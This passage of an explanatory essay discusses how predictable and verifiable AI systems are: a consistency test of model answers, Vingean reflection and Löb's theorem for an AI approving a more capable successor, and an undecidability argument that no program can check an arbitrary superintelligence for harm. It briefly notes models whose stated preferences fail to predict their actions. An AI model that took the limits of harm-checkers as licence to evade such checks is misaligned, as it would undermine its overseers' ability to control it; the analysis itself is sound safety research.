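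Graham and colleagues also ran their own experiment, asking each model 175 questions with clear or important answers, 20 times each. One was whether it is okay to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the rest back. On average, leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the equivalent of about 1.06 incompatible answers per question. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave about 2.4, so consistency depends on training as well as size. The questions were short and the test was designed to catch only obvious contradictions, so the results are weak evidence of how consistently a model works through a task that takes hours.

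*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have more consistent preferences, and argues that developers increasingly train models to be coherent. Developers also want models that can finish long tasks, and a model that loses track of what it is doing will struggle to do that. But the paper also cites studies which found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its current task, and that its stated preferences don't predict what it does on real tasks. A model can therefore be consistent in what it says about its goals and still be hard to predict.

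How often a system fails matters more for predicting its successes than whether its failures are consistent. If it succeeds at 99% of similar tasks, people can be confident that it will succeed at the next one. Consistency matters for predicting the failures themselves, because people who have seen a systematic failure can expect it to happen again in the same conditions, but they can predict only the rate of random failures.

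### Approving a more capable successor

An AI that designs a more capable successor also has to predict a greater mind. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the designer has to reason about its successor abstractly, because Vinge's principle rules out predicting the successor's actions in detail.

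Suppose the successor takes an action only after proving from certain axioms that the action is safe. The designer can then reason that whatever the axioms prove is true, and so every action the successor takes will be safe. The designer doesn't need to list the possible actions, because this conclusion also covers those it could never have thought of.

The difficulty is showing that whatever the axioms prove is true. If the designer uses the same axioms as the successor, it has to prove that its own axioms are reliable. If it can, it can also prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, the axioms then prove 0 = 1. The designer can then use this to prove anything, including that a dangerous action is safe.

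Kurt Gödel had already proved a special case in 1931. Since 0 doesn't equal 1, the statement "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that 0 = 1 has no proof, which means the axioms never contradict themselves. Consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic therefore can't prove their own consistency.

A designer can get round this by giving its successor weaker axioms. In Slepnev's example of an agent that can simulate its predictor, the predictor used set theory to prove that the agent's axioms of arithmetic were reliable. But if each successor must use weaker axioms than its designer, the process can't go on forever. A designer with ten levels of axioms below its own, each provably reliable from the level above, could start a line of ten successors, but the tenth would have no weaker axioms to give an eleventh.

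An agent that trusts its future self without proof can have a different problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to press a button but can do so on any day. Today it trusts its future self to make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. *Embedded Agency* adds that results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome instead of the best one.

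Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would rely entirely on formal proofs, but studied proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning. An agent can also use probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their logical inductors learn, in a certain sense, to trust their own later estimates. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) still discusses the difficulty alongside other theoretical obstacles to self-improvement.

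The theorems limit how far an agent can prove that a successor it designs is trustworthy. The agent would have the same difficulty with an exact copy of itself, so the problem doesn't come from the successor's greater capability. The agent can still have good reasons to trust its successor, just as people use arithmetic every day without a proof from its own axioms that it is consistent.

### Can a program check a superintelligence for harm?

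Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no program can decide whether an arbitrary superintelligence will harm people. Their proof resembles that of Rice's theorem. Given any program and input, one can write a new program that runs the original on that input in isolation, then harms people. The new program harms people only if the original stops, so a program that could always predict harm could also solve the halting problem.

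They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input and could harm people. They conclude that nobody can write a program that always stops a superintelligence when it would do harm and lets it act when it wouldn't.

The main objection is that a particular system isn't an arbitrary program, and engineers may be able to prove it safe if they design it with the proof in mind. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that such proofs work only for very restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general programming language and take the state of the whole world as its input.

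The verified kernel seL4 is a counterexample to part of this reply, because it can run arbitrary programs and still has properties that people can prove. Its programmers wrote it in C, a general programming language, and the proof about how the kernel behaves holds for whatever programs its users install.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use the example of the busy beaver. Of all the simple machines of a given size that eventually stop, it is the one that writes the most symbols. No program can find the busy beaver for every size. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the best candidate among machines with five internal states in 1989. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that it was the busy beaver, because about 40 other machines seemed to run forever but might still have stopped. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining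 case with a proof that a computer could check, confirming that the 1989 machine is the busy beaver. People can therefore answer particular cases of a question that no program can answer in general, though it may take decades. Some machines with six states look much harder.

A safety checker could also block any action that it can't prove harmless. This would prevent harm if its definition of harm were right, but it would block many harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods may work in practice, with a small rate of error.

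Defining harm may be the hardest part of checking for it. Engineers can specify exactly which memory a program may use, but whether it harms people depends on the rest of the world. A checker that tested whether an air conditioner could burn, poison or electrocute anyone would have approved one that damaged the ozone layer. A superintelligence might also cause harm in ways that nobody had thought to include in the definition.

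Today's most capable systems are also not designed to make such proofs possible. They have many billions of weights, while researchers at the Alignment Research Center had trouble with a network with only 432 weights.
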